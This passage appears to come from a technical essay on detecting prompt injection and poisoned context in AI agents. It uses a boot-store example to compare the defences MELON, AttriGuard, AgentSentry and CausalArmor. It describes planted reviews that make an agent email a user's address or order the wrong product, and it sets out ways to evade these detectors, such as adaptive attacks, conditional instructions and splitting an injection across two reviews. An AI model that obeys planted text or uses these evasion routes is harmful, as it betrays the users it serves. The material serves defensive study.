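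Longer sessions can be worse. In a second experiment, three models tracked things such as budgets and stock over 100 turns, answering a new question at each turn. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. Giving the models a correct summary of the current state instead of the history raised their accuracy over the whole dialogue by 52 to 59 percentage points. The models were not the strongest available, and a newer one might do better. But comparing turn 30 of such a session with a short, correct summary would have raised an alarm in nearly every clean dialogue.

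Consistent answers within a session don't show that it is free of poisoning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, the similarity between its repeated replies to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model with the wrong budget in its context, for example, can consistently use that budget in its calculations.

A model can give different answers even when the context is identical. In *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 solved nine programming problems five times each, in separate sessions at temperature 0. On problems that the model worked through step by step, Song reports that the similarity between two solutions ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, where 1 means identical, although one problem's average in the results works out to 0.29. Song attributes the variation to the way servers schedule and batch their computations. On two other problems, where the model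 had apparently memorised the published solution, all five solutions were byte-for-byte identical.

The study is small and looked for memorised benchmark answers, not poisoned sessions. It still shows that, even at temperature 0, a defender can't compare one answer from each context and attribute any difference in the text to the context. Temperature 0 can also hide a real effect, because the recommendation usually stays the same as long as "Alder" remains the most likely answer.

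### Calibrating on clean sessions

The store can measure these harmless effects by running the same comparison on sessions it believes to be clean. These sessions should match the suspect one in model version, system prompt, temperature, length, subject and tools. The store also has to build their references in the same way, so if it removes all reviews from the suspect session, it has to do the same for the clean ones. The date can matter too, because the default chat template for Llama-3.1 inserts the current date, as Gao and colleagues noticed when they tried to reproduce what commercial services send to the model.

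The store then scores every clean session and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them exceeds it. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of the clean sessions stay below. Suppose that in 30 of 300 clean sessions, removing the reviews changes the share of replies for the recommended boots by at least 45 points. The suspect session's gap of 45 points is then unremarkable, despite its *p*-value of 0.006, because one clean session in ten has a gap at least as large. If only one of the 300 has such a gap, the suspect session is worth investigating.

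A small set of clean sessions can't confirm a low false-positive rate. If a detector raises no alarm in *n* clean sessions, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

at 95% confidence, a formula that Şenol uses to judge his own tests. Twelve quiet sessions only show that the rate is below 22%. To show that it is below 1%, the store needs 299 without a single alarm. These should not be the sessions it used to choose the measure or the threshold, because it would then have fitted the detector to them.

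Some of the sessions assumed to be clean may be poisoned. If one session in 1,000 is poisoned, a random set of 300 has a 26% chance of containing at least one. A poisoned session may well have one of the highest scores, and those scores determine a strict threshold. Someone should read the highest-scoring sessions before the store relies on them.

Thresholds also go out of date. In one of Şenol's tests, a detector that tracked accuracy had its threshold set on GPT-4o-mini and raised no alarm in 12 dialogues of constant difficulty with that model. With the same threshold, it raised an alarm in 3 of 12 such dialogues with Llama-3 70B. A store that changes its model or substantially changes its system prompt should recalibrate. It should also set separate thresholds for early and late turns if clean sessions drift as they grow longer.

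### When attacks are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but its consequences depend on how many sessions are poisoned. Suppose one session in 1,000 is, and the detector catches 80% of them. Among 100,000 sessions, the store would see:

| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 80 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,079 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms are true, or about 7%. An employee who investigated them all would find 12 or 13 healthy sessions for every poisoned one, and might stop taking the alarms seriously. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the share of true alarms only to about 9%, whereas lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still catching 80% of poisoned sessions would increase it to 44%.

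The store could run a second check on the flagged sessions. Repeating the same comparison with new replies removes false alarms caused by random sampling, but not those with a stable, innocent cause, such as the shopper's remark about her wide feet in session C5. Comparing against a different reference is more likely to remove these. If the second check kept 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, 72 true and about 100 false alarms would remain, so 42% of the remaining alarms would be true. The store would then catch 72% of the poisoned sessions instead of 80%.

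The store could also test only sessions that contain new reviews from unverified accounts. If one in 50 of these is poisoned, 62% of the original detector's alarms would be true. Testing fewer sessions would also save a great deal of money, but the store would miss any attack that arrived by another route.

### Testing more than once in a session

Planted content can take effect late, so the store has good reason to test a session repeatedly, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent and each had a false-positive rate of 1%, nine tests would flag 8.6% of clean sessions, and 67 tests would flag 49%. Tests within one session share most of their context, so the real figures are probably lower, but the store can't assume they stay near 1%.

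The simplest correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, so each added test makes all of them less sensitive. For example, if Alder got 18 of the 20 reference replies, a single Fisher's test at 1% would raise an alarm if Alder got 9 or fewer of the 20 suspect replies. With nine tests, the limit for each is 0.11%, and an alarm would require 7 or fewer. With 67 tests, it would require 5 or fewer.

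This correction is safe but often stricter than necessary, because it ignores the overlap between tests. To account for the overlap, the store can run the full schedule of tests on each clean session, record only the highest score, and set the threshold from those scores. Şenol followed the same principle, choosing the most sensitive setting at which no more than 5% of the stationary dialogues triggered an alarm at any point. In the long dialogues with full history, accuracy collapsed even when the dialogue was stationary, so most of the detectors that watched accuracy had no setting that met this target.

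Şenol also worked out how little a single session can reveal. Suppose a monitor watches yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether each answer is right, and raises an alarm when their average over the last *n* falls too low. To detect a fall from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub> with a given probability, the fall has to be at least

(*z*<sub>α</sub> √[*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>)] + *z*<sub>β</sub> √[*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)]) / √*n*,

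where *z*<sub>α</sub> and *z*<sub>β</sub> are constants that depend on the permitted false-positive rate and the desired detection rate. With a normal rate of 80%, a window of 20 outcomes, 5% false positives and 80% detection, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points. If the monitor looks 67 times and divides the 5% among the looks, the figure rises to 38 points. In simulations of the detectors that Şenol actually used, a single session needed a fall of about 50 points.

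Pooling sessions helps because *n* grows with the number of sessions. With 18 sessions, the smallest detectable fall is 5 points for one look and 9 points for 67 looks. A planted review reaches every shopper whose assistant looks up the same boots, so the boot store could pool all sessions that contain a given review and detect an effect too small to notice in any one of them. Pooling doesn't help against an attacker who targets a single customer.

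### Whole reports and single claims

The boot question has a short answer, but many agents write long reports. A defender might compare two reports by their overall similarity. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tested this idea on agents that search the web and write a report with sources. In one attack, the researchers simulated adding 12 words to a Reddit search result to recommend Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. The agent's report then recommended it alongside real restaurants.

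For each successful attack, they compared the poisoned report with a clean report on the same question. As a baseline, they compared clean reports on different questions within the same topic. They measured similarity using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. A higher similarity score means two reports are more alike.

| System | Poisoned and clean report, same question | Two clean reports, same topic |
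|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

The poisoned reports were closer to their clean counterparts than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. A second measure, which compares the texts word by word, gave the same result. A filter that looks for reports unusual for their topic would therefore let these through.

Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally that checking outputs for similarity doesn't work, but their baseline makes poisoned reports look normal too easily to support that conclusion. Two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on two different questions, whether or not one is poisoned. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between two clean reports on the same question, which they didn't measure. The poisoned reports would stand out if such pairs typically scored 0.95, but would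 look normal if they scored 0.86.

Whole-text similarity is still likely to fail, because the attack changes so little of the text. Suppose ten of a report's 50 claims change each time the agent runs, because it finds different pages or chooses different examples. Two clean reports then agree on 80% of their claims. If the planted text changes one more claim, agreement falls to 78%, a difference too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

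Comparing specific claims keeps the planted one from being averaged with the other 49. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, no report named the attacker's product or restaurant unless the agent had retrieved the poisoned text. When Co-STORM retrieved it in the basic version of the attack, about half its reports included the name. A defender who ran the agent 20 times with the poisoned page and 20 times without it might therefore find Sol Azteca in 10 of the first 20 reports and none of the other 20. Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.0004 for that difference.

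But the defender doesn't know in advance which claim to check, and testing 50 claims brings back the problem of repeated tests. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, each claim has to reach a *p*-value of 0.001. Ten reports against none meets this threshold, but nine against none gives 0.0012 and does not. The defender can run fewer tests by choosing beforehand a few claims that would matter if they were false, such as which product the report recommends, what it costs and whether it is safe.

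An invented restaurant is the easiest case because its name never turns up by accident, whereas Birch is a real product that some clean sessions recommend. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the poisoned report also names two other restaurants, Casa Garcia's and Cazuela's, that don't appear in the excerpt from the clean report. It cites the poisoned Reddit page for both of them and for Sol Azteca. Taking that page out of the reference might remove all three names, in which case the comparison couldn't show which of them was false. Someone would still have to check whether the restaurants exist.

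## Re-running an agent with part of its context changed

An agent's actions are easier to compare than the claims in a long report. An agent acts by outputting a tool call, which consists of a function name and arguments, such as "place order" with the product Alder. Two calls match if their function names and arguments match, even if the model explains them differently.

In one test in *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the detector missed 0.95% of attacks when it compared only the tool calls, and 17.33% when it also compared the text the model wrote around them. Two calls can match even if their arguments are in a different order. The body of an email may vary between two runs without an attack, but its recipient should not.

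The software around the model receives each tool call before it is executed. It can hold the call, re-execute the step with part of the context masked, weakened or removed, and discard any calls the second run proposes. Four detectors use this re-execution or a similar method, and they differ mainly in which part of the context they change.

Suppose that in turn 9 the shopper asks the assistant to choose the boots and order them. Birch's seller can now attack in two ways. His review can instruct the assistant to email him the shopper's address, which adds a task she never set, or it can falsely claim that Alder's seams leak, so that the assistant orders Birch. The four detectors work much better against the added task than against the false claim.

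### Hiding the user's request

MELON re-runs the agent with the user's request removed and the suspect text left in place. If the tool outputs contain no planted instruction, nothing in the second run prompts the model to call a tool. If they do contain one, the model may follow it with or without the user's request, so the same call can appear in both runs. MELON therefore raises an alarm when the tool calls match, unlike detectors that look for divergence between runs.

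With *T* for the user's request, *A* for the agent's earlier actions and *O* for the tool outputs, Zhu and colleagues assume that under a successful attack

*P*(next action | *T*, *A*, *O*) ≈ *P*(next action | *O*),

while for a benign action the left side is much larger than the right. At each step, the detector does the following:

1. Join all the tool outputs so far into one text.
2. Give this text to the model with a neutral request, for example to summarise it and carry out any instructions in it.
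3. Store any calls from this masked run in a cache, without executing them.
4. Compare each call that the real agent proposes with every call in the cache, using embeddings of short descriptions of the calls.
5. Stop the agent if any similarity exceeds 0.8.

The masked run includes a neutral request because a model that sees only tool outputs tends to imitate them and make arbitrary tool calls. When the researchers deleted the user's request without replacing it, attack success rose from 0.95% to 2.70%. The cache is needed because the masked run has no user task to do first, so it may send the seller's email several steps before the real assistant does. Without the cache, 1.75% of attacks succeeded.

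Many planted instructions fail to sway the real agent. Raising an alarm whenever the masked run makes any call would be simpler, but it would interrupt the real agent in these cases, when it was doing its job properly.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, with 629 attack cases and four ways of wording the injection. On GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed for the user without doing anything for the attacker, from 69.08% to 58.78%, partly because MELON ends the run when it raises an alarm. The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls.

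A benign call can recur in the masked run if the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document. MELON raised false alarms on 9 of 97 harmless tasks, and all nine were of this kind, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Zhu and colleagues count these as real security risks, since anyone who can edit the list controls the agent, but users may still see repeated alarms about their own to-do lists as false.

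The researchers also examined 66 attacks that got past the detector. In 48 of them, the attack required only a text reply, such as one persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it would have nothing to compare if the store's assistant recommended boots but never ordered them. In another ten, the real run reused information it already had while the masked run fetched it again, so the calls didn't match. The other eight involved information or functions that the model had made up.

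The paper's subtitle calls the defence "provable". This refers to a version that uses *n* different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If benign calls average *μ* and the threshold is *θ*, the false-positive rate is at most

exp(−2*n*(*θ* − *μ*)²),

and a matching formula bounds the missed attacks. For 100 requests, a threshold of 0.5, and averages of 0.3 for benign and 0.7 for malicious calls, the bound is about 0.0003. (The paper gives 0.00018, but its formula gives 0.00034.) The proof assumes that malicious calls score above the threshold on average, which is exactly what an attacker would try to prevent. It would also take 100 masked runs at every step.

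*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a rival method, tested MELON against an attacker who knew how it worked, saw its decisions and could try 200 versions of each attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 50 of 61 cases, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. A planted instruction that applies only under certain conditions might also get round MELON. If the review requests an email only when somebody is buying boots, that email may never appear in a masked run without a buyer.

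### Weakening the tool outputs

AttriGuard keeps the user's request, rewrites the tool outputs so that they still inform the agent but are less able to direct it, and re-runs the agent. If the agent proposes the same call again, the user's request probably accounts for it, and AttriGuard carries it out. Otherwise, AttriGuard blocks the call.

He and colleagues define the control effect of the tool outputs on a call *c* as

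ln *P*(*c* | *H*) − ln *P*(*c* | *H*<sub>0</sub>),

where *H* is the agent's full context and *H*<sub>0</sub> is the same context with outputs that supply only facts. If the probability of emailing the seller were 0.60 in the full context and 0.01 in the other, the control effect would be about 4.1. Many commercial interfaces don't give these probabilities, so AttriGuard uses one rerun as a rough substitute, in which the call either survives or doesn't.

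A second model does the rewriting, at one of three levels:

- Level 1 turns structured data into ordinary sentences, because models learn to make tool calls in similar formats.
- Level 2 also puts instructions in the third person. A demand to send a report becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it.
- Level 3 also weakens the reasons. A claim that the task requires a payment becomes a claim that the payment is relevant to it.

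The rerun keeps the agent's real earlier actions word for word so that small differences in planning can't accumulate. A call goes through if the rerun calls the same function with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model reads the user's request and both versions of the call, then decides whether the original call still serves the request. If a call is blocked, the agent receives an empty result with a warning and continues with the user's task.

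The table shows the effect of these choices on GPT-4.1-mini, under an attack that names the tools and arguments the agent should use.

| Setting | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 76.47% | 69.57% | 12.17% |
| Level 2 | 70.59% | 66.96% | 0.00% |
| Level 3 | 67.65% | 67.39% | 0.00% |
| Level 2, exact matches only | 64.71% | 63.04% | 0.00% |
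| Agent works only from rewritten outputs | 61.76% | 54.35% | 0.00% |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 eliminates all successful attacks. The effect on harmless tasks is uncertain, because the figures for them differ by multiples of 1/34, which suggests that there were only 34 tasks. The drop of about six percentage points would then be two tasks. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking because rewriting loses details that the agent needs. In the last row, an agent that had only the rewritten text completed far fewer tasks.

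Across four attacks on AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 16.89% to zero on Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15.48% to zero on Llama 3.3 70B. Completion of the user's task under attack rose by about ten points on Gemini and hardly changed on Llama. However, the evaluation excluded 62 of the 944 attack cases because the attacker only needed the agent to output text or the user had left the decision to outside content. Text-only attacks made up most of MELON's misses, so AttriGuard reached zero on an easier set of attacks.

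Tasks took about three times as long with AttriGuard, 32 seconds instead of 11 on Gemini. Long tasks are also harder to check without blocking legitimate calls, because each call has to pass its own rerun. On travel tasks, which can need up to 18 calls, Llama completed roughly 20% fewer harmless tasks with AttriGuard than without it.

AttriGuard at level 3 did much better than MELON against the attacker with 200 attempts. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases on Gemini and 6 of 61 on Llama, and allowing 500 attempts on Gemini produced no more successes. All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The attacker had removed the commanding language until little remained but a hint that the site had more information. An agent might visit such a site anyway to help its user, and the text no longer contained an order that rewriting could weaken.

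### Four replays and a repair

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies both the user's request and the tool output, which gives four combinations. In the masked replays, a control question replaces the user's request. The model has to judge whether the tool output is meant to direct the agent and, if so, quote the relevant passages and give the call they would lead to. To produce the sanitised output, the software finds the quoted passages in the tool output and removes their instructions, leaving the rest unchanged.

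Suppose that the store's assistant orders Alder in one step and, following the planted instruction, emails the seller in the next. The replays might come out like this:

| Request | Tool output | Replay of the order step | Replay of the email step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's | Original | Order Alder | Email seller |
| Shopper's | Sanitised | Order Alder | No call |
| Control question | Original | Email seller | Email seller |
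| Control question | Sanitised | No call | No call |

Each contrast subtracts how often a call appears in one replay from how often it appears in another. Zhang and colleagues run each replay once with deterministic settings, so a call scores 1 if it appears and 0 if it doesn't.

| Contrast | What it isolates | Order step | Email step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopper's request minus control question, original output | Whether the proposed call depends on her request | 1 | 0 |
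| Original minus sanitised output, shopper's request | Whether the proposed call depends on the removed instructions | 0 | 1 |
| Original minus sanitised output, control question | Whether the removed instructions explain the call that the control question brought out | 1 | 1 |
| Shopper's request minus control question, sanitised output | Whether the proposed call depends on her request once the output is clean | 1 | 0 |

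The main rule raises an alarm when both contrasts between original and sanitised output are positive. Here that happens only at the email step. The order step raises no alarm, even though the planted instruction is already in the context, because the user asked for the order and it still appears in the sanitised output.

In a similar case from the paper, a user wants to schedule a lunch, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to forward his email. The agent looks up a contact and creates the event, and it still makes both calls when re-run with the instruction removed. Then it proposes to read his unread email. It doesn't propose that call without the instruction, so AgentSentry withholds it.

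Two further rules cover slower attacks. The trend rule checks whether the contrasts over three successive steps show the agent's behaviour shifting from the user's request towards the tool output. The memory rule stores harmful calls that the control question brought out earlier and raises an alarm if the agent later proposes one of them. On the office tasks with Qwen3-Max, switching off the main rule let 19.64% of attacks through, compared with 1.96% for the trend rule and 1.07% for the memory rule.

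After an alarm, the sanitised output replaces the original in the live context, and the model proposes its next step again. The software allows an action with outside effects only if policy permits the tool and every sensitive argument is supported by the user's request, the trusted state or the remaining output. The store's assistant would keep the honest reviews and finish the order without emailing the seller. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the agent at each alarm instead of repairing its context, attack success stayed at zero, but the share of the 560 office tasks it completed fell from 92.32% to 55.36%.

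Another of their cases resembles the boot store example. A user asks for the best hotels in Paris and London, and an instruction planted among the hotel reviews tells the agent to recommend a different hotel. The undefended agent makes no wrong calls and picks the right hotels and prices, but it opens its answer with the attacker's recommendation. AgentSentry catches this because the control question finds the instruction, and the trend rule then triggers a clean-up before the agent writes its answer. The agent proposed the same next call with and without the instruction, so the alarm came from finding a command in the text, not from a change in the agent's actions.

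On AgentDojo, none of 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.39%. AgentSentry intervened in 2, 5 and 4 of the 97 harmless tasks on the three models respectively. It did worse on longer workflows of up to 24 steps, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded and it intervened in 9 of 96 harmless runs. With AgentSentry, the average attacked task took 50 seconds instead of 26, and the average harmless task took 38 instead of 17. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but the software must be able to save and restore the agent's state at every step.

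### Removing one passage at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, keep the proposed call fixed and measure how much less probable it becomes when they remove part of the context. For a call *Y*, a context *C* and a part *X* of it, the leave-one-out score is

Δ<sub>*X*</sub>(*Y*) = ln *P*(*Y* | *C*) − ln *P*(*Y* | *C* without *X*).

They divide it by the number of tokens in *Y*, so that scores for long and short calls are comparable. They compute it for the user's request *U* and for each untrusted passage *S*, and flag *S* if

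Δ<sub>*S*</sub> > Δ<sub>*U*</sub> − *τ*.

When *τ* is zero, the default, an alarm means an outside passage supports the call more than the user's request does. A larger *τ* flags more passages.

The table applies this to the boot store with invented probabilities. The review in question is honest in the first row, contains the planted instruction in the second, and makes the false claim about Alder's seams in the third. The table doesn't divide by the length of the call because doing so wouldn't change any of the verdicts.

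| Proposed call | Full context | Without her request | Without the review | Δ for her request | Δ for the review | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order Alder | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.60 | 6.11 | 0.41 | no |
| Email seller | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 0.18 | 6.91 | yes |
| Order Birch | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 6.11 | 2.89 | no |

In the second row, for example, the score for the review is ln(0.60/0.0006), or 6.91. The assistant would be almost as likely to email the seller if the shopper had asked for nothing, but would hardly ever do so without the review.

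The third row is a miss. The review raises the probability of ordering Birch from 0.05 to 0.90, but without the shopper's request the assistant would be unlikely to order anything. The method therefore attributes the call mostly to her request, even though the review corrupted the call. If the call has 12 tokens, a *τ* of 0.3 would flag it and still pass the honest order in the first row. The same *τ* would also flag an honest review with equal influence, such as one that revealed a real fault in Alder.

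Commercial models often don't give the probabilities that the formula needs, so a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B, computes them for all versions of the context in one batch. This assumes that the small model reacts to the text much as the agent does. Kim and colleagues tested this indirectly by trying several small models and found that those above 12 billion parameters gave near-perfect protection. To save time, CausalArmor checks only risky calls, such as those that send messages or write files.

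After an alarm, another model cleans the flagged passage, and the software replaces the agent's written reasoning from that point on with a placeholder. The agent then proposes its call again. The software removes the reasoning because it may already reflect the planted instruction, much as an assistant's own reply can keep a false claim in a session. Leaving the reasoning in raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

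Kim and colleagues also tested a retail agent on DoomArena, a benchmark in which the attacker reads the conversation and plants tailored instructions in the product catalogue. CausalArmor cut the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.87% to 3.65%. The agent completed 70.96% of harmless tasks, down from 73.57%, and took 38% longer.

They give a theoretical bound as well. Over *T* steps with *M* harmful actions available, the chance of a successful attack is at most

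*T* × *M* × exp(−(*β* + *γ*)),

where *β* measures how strongly the model prefers the right action when it sees no untrusted text, and *γ* how well the cleaning works. With ten steps and five harmful actions, *β* + *γ* = 5 gives a bound of 34%, and reaching 1% takes about 8.5. The paper doesn't directly measure *γ*, so the formula can't say how safe a particular agent is.

Two planted reviews that both request the email could hide each other's influence, as a poisoned system prompt and a poisoned review can. Removing either one might lower the probability only from 0.60 to 0.55, a score of 0.09. That is less than the 0.18 for the shopper's request, so CausalArmor would flag neither review. Kim and colleagues describe splitting an attack like this as a likely way to evade their method.

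### The four methods compared

Each method's results in this table come from the paper that introduced it. The last column gives the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the user wanted, except for CausalArmor.

| Method | Extra model calls | Access needed | Test | Attack success, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | One per step, plus embeddings | Text and tool calls | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 69.1% → 58.8% |
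| AttriGuard | One per step, plus rewriting and sometimes a judge | Text and tool calls | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% → 0% | 42.7% → 52.3% |
| AgentSentry | About five per attacked task, 3.5 per harmless one | Text, tool calls and saved states | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 50.4% → 74.1% |
| CausalArmor | One batch on a small model per risky call, plus cleaning after an alarm | Token probabilities from the small model | DoomArena, Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% → 3.7% | 73.6% → 71.0% (harmless tasks) |

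The rows differ in model, attacks and the cases that the researchers left out, so they don't rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues ran all four on the same version of AgentDojo. These are their averages over three kinds of attack, with GPT-4o first and Qwen3-Max second:

| Method | Attack success | User's task completed under attack | Harmless tasks with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% / 33.2% | 50.4% / 57.7% | 0% / 0% |
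| MELON | 1.0% / 1.7% | 30.3% / 41.1% | 23.7% / 14.4% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% / 7.3% | 72.3% / 74.9% | 25.8% / 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% / 12.0% | 55.9% / 53.4% | 57.7% / 66.0% |
| AgentSentry | 0% / 0% | 74.1% / 82.5% | 2.1% / 4.1% |

AgentSentry did best, but its developers ran the test, and researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own. The results for the rival methods differ greatly from those in the original papers. Kim and colleagues reported near-zero attack success on AgentDojo for CausalArmor, and He and colleagues reported zero for AttriGuard. He and colleagues had found a similar gap for MELON, which let through 10.46% of attacks on Llama 3.3 70B in their tests and 1.27% in those of Zhu and colleagues, although the attacks were not all the same.

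The interventions in the last column have different effects. MELON ends the task, while CausalArmor only cleans a passage and lets the agent try again. On GPT-4o, CausalArmor intervened in more than half of the harmless tasks, yet the agent still completed 71% of them, compared with 78% without a defence.

A store choosing between these methods would have to repeat the comparison on its own assistant, using the same model, tools and attacks for each. The choice matters less for an assistant that only looks things up and recommends products, because MELON, AttriGuard and CausalArmor examine only tool calls.

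### When the plant changes the task itself

All four methods check for outside text that acts like an instruction. The false claim about Alder's seams contains no instruction, so it would probably get past all four. In MELON's masked run, the model would summarise the claim and order nothing, so the real order would have no match in the cache. AttriGuard would rewrite the claim as a statement that a review reports leaks, and the assistant would order Birch again. With AgentSentry's control question, there would be no command to remove, so the original and sanitised outputs would be identical. CausalArmor would attribute the order mainly to the shopper, as in the third row of the worked example.

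Zhang and colleagues found this gap in AgentSentry when they designed attacks against it. Five of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent supplied a false recipient for a message the user wanted to send. AgentSentry stopped the three that still contained procedural wording and missed the two that gave the address as a plain fact. In the website hint that got past AttriGuard, the attacker's goal similarly looked like a reasonable part of the user's task.

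Half of the 96 attacks in the longer workflows left the tool and recipient unchanged but made the agent collect more information than the user had asked for and include it in a message she had authorised. AgentSentry let 7 of these 48 attacks through with its trend rule on and 43 with it off. Of all 96 attacks, CausalArmor let 37 through, AttriGuard 71 and MELON 32. MELON stopped the others only by withholding the message the user wanted, so it completed none of the tasks.

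In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call this task tampering. Their team at Amazon built a benchmark of 90 cases in which the attacker corrupts a decision that the user's own task requires. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false reason to pay $1,074.99.

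The researchers wrote up to six versions of each attack, all with the same harmful result. One version is a direct demand to refund the larger amount. The others use an invented rule about repair costs, a threatened chargeback, a claim that the system can't process a smaller sum, a reinterpretation of the displayed figure or a misstatement of the authorised total. Only some of these read like instructions. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of the direct demands to 2.4%, but 9.5% of the reinterpretations and 12.1% of the false statements about the current state still worked. Restricting which tools the agent may use had almost no effect, because the agent needs the refund tool anyway. With that defence, 15.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% without it.

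These rates show that a defence can be good at stopping commands and much worse at stopping false claims that lead to the same action. They don't measure how well MELON or the other three defences here would do, because the Amazon team tested seven others.

Comparing the agent's behaviour with and without the whole review would catch the false claim, but it would also flag honest reviews that change what the agent orders. To limit false alarms, the four methods allow factual claims to influence the agent, so they can miss a seller who lies without giving it instructions.

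A defender could narrow the problem by comparing only the decisions that the suspect content should not affect. The Amazon team defines an injection as content intended to influence a decision its source has no right to determine. In the refund case, the buyer's evidence should not affect the refund amount, so a defender could run the step again without the evidence and compare only that amount. If the refund drops from $1,074.99 to $899.99, the evidence has improperly influenced the amount, whatever its wording.

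The same test would work for the boots if the shopper had told the assistant to rely on the product database for waterproofing. But if she had asked what other buyers say about leaks, the reviews would be the proper source. A false review would then count as misinformation under the Amazon team's definition, and detecting it would usually require independent evidence, such as a returned pair of Alders with intact seams.

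## Comparing the model's internal activations

A planted review can affect the model's computations without changing its answer, as it may have done in session P5. An operator who runs the model on their own machines can look for such effects in the activations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These depend on all the text up to that token, so the last token's activations can carry information about the whole context.

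A linear probe turns such a list into a score. It multiplies each number *h*<sub>i</sub> by a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and adds up the results:

score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*.

Training finds the weights and the constant *b* that best separate two sets of labelled examples, such as contexts with and without injected text. This doesn't change the model, and computing the score takes almost no time. But the weights can reflect any difference between the two sets, including ones unrelated to the injection.

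### Before and after the untrusted text

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used a probe to compare two contexts. Their method, TaskTracker, works as follows:

1. Give the model the user's request, followed by an unfinished sentence in which it has to list the requests it is about to carry out.
2. Read the activations of the last token, before the model writes anything.
3. Do the same with the request and the untrusted document together.
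4. Subtract the first set of activations from the second.
5. Use a linear probe to classify the difference as clean or poisoned.

The reference context here is the request on its own. Even a harmless document changes the activations, so the difference is never zero, and the probe has to learn which changes indicate an injected task.

Abdelnabi and colleagues trained the probes on harmless injected tasks, such as trivia questions, and tested them on jailbreaks and malicious instructions. For each of six open models, the best layer tested had an AUROC of at least 0.99. They also used a harder private set of about 13,000 cases, which included long documents, several languages and code. On that set, the probe for Phi-3 14B scored 0.934, or 0.989 after retraining on similar data, and a commercial text classifier scored 0.959. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical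 interest.

Harmless text that contains instructions was harder to classify. The researchers asked Mixtral 8x7B to summarise 1,000 ordinary chat transcripts and checked its activations with a version of TaskTracker that measures a distance instead of training a linear probe. The distance averaged 0.55 for clean documents, 1.57 for poisoned ones and 1.15 for the transcripts. When the prompt firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the transcripts, their average fell to 0.54. An operator who changes the system prompt may therefore have to recalibrate this kind of detector too.

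Abdelnabi and colleagues said they didn't know what the activations captured. The probes already worked fairly well in early layers, and they thought this might be because the activations captured the structure of the text rather than its meaning. Later tests of other probes gave good reason to take that possibility seriously.

### When attention collapses onto a few documents

Attention weights are internal values that set how much the model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. *When Context Bites* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect documents that support a false answer. Such documents needn't contain a command, so the method is relevant to the false claim about Alder's seams, which the re-execution methods would probably miss.

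Llama-3.1-8B received five retrieved documents for each question, and in the poisoned cases two of the five were planted. The planted documents made the model more confident, as measured by the average probability of the tokens it wrote. Its answers also varied less over ten samples. A monitor that looks for hesitant or inconsistent answers would therefore tend to pass the poisoned ones. Less variation helps a comparison across contexts, because a store needs fewer replies to detect a shift when nearly all of them recommend Birch.

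To see where the attention went, Ren and colleagues added up the attention that the answer's tokens paid to each document and divided it by the document's length. If *w*<sub>k</sub> is document *k*'s share of the total, the entropy

*H* = −(sum over all documents of *w*<sub>k</sub> × ln *w*<sub>k</sub>)

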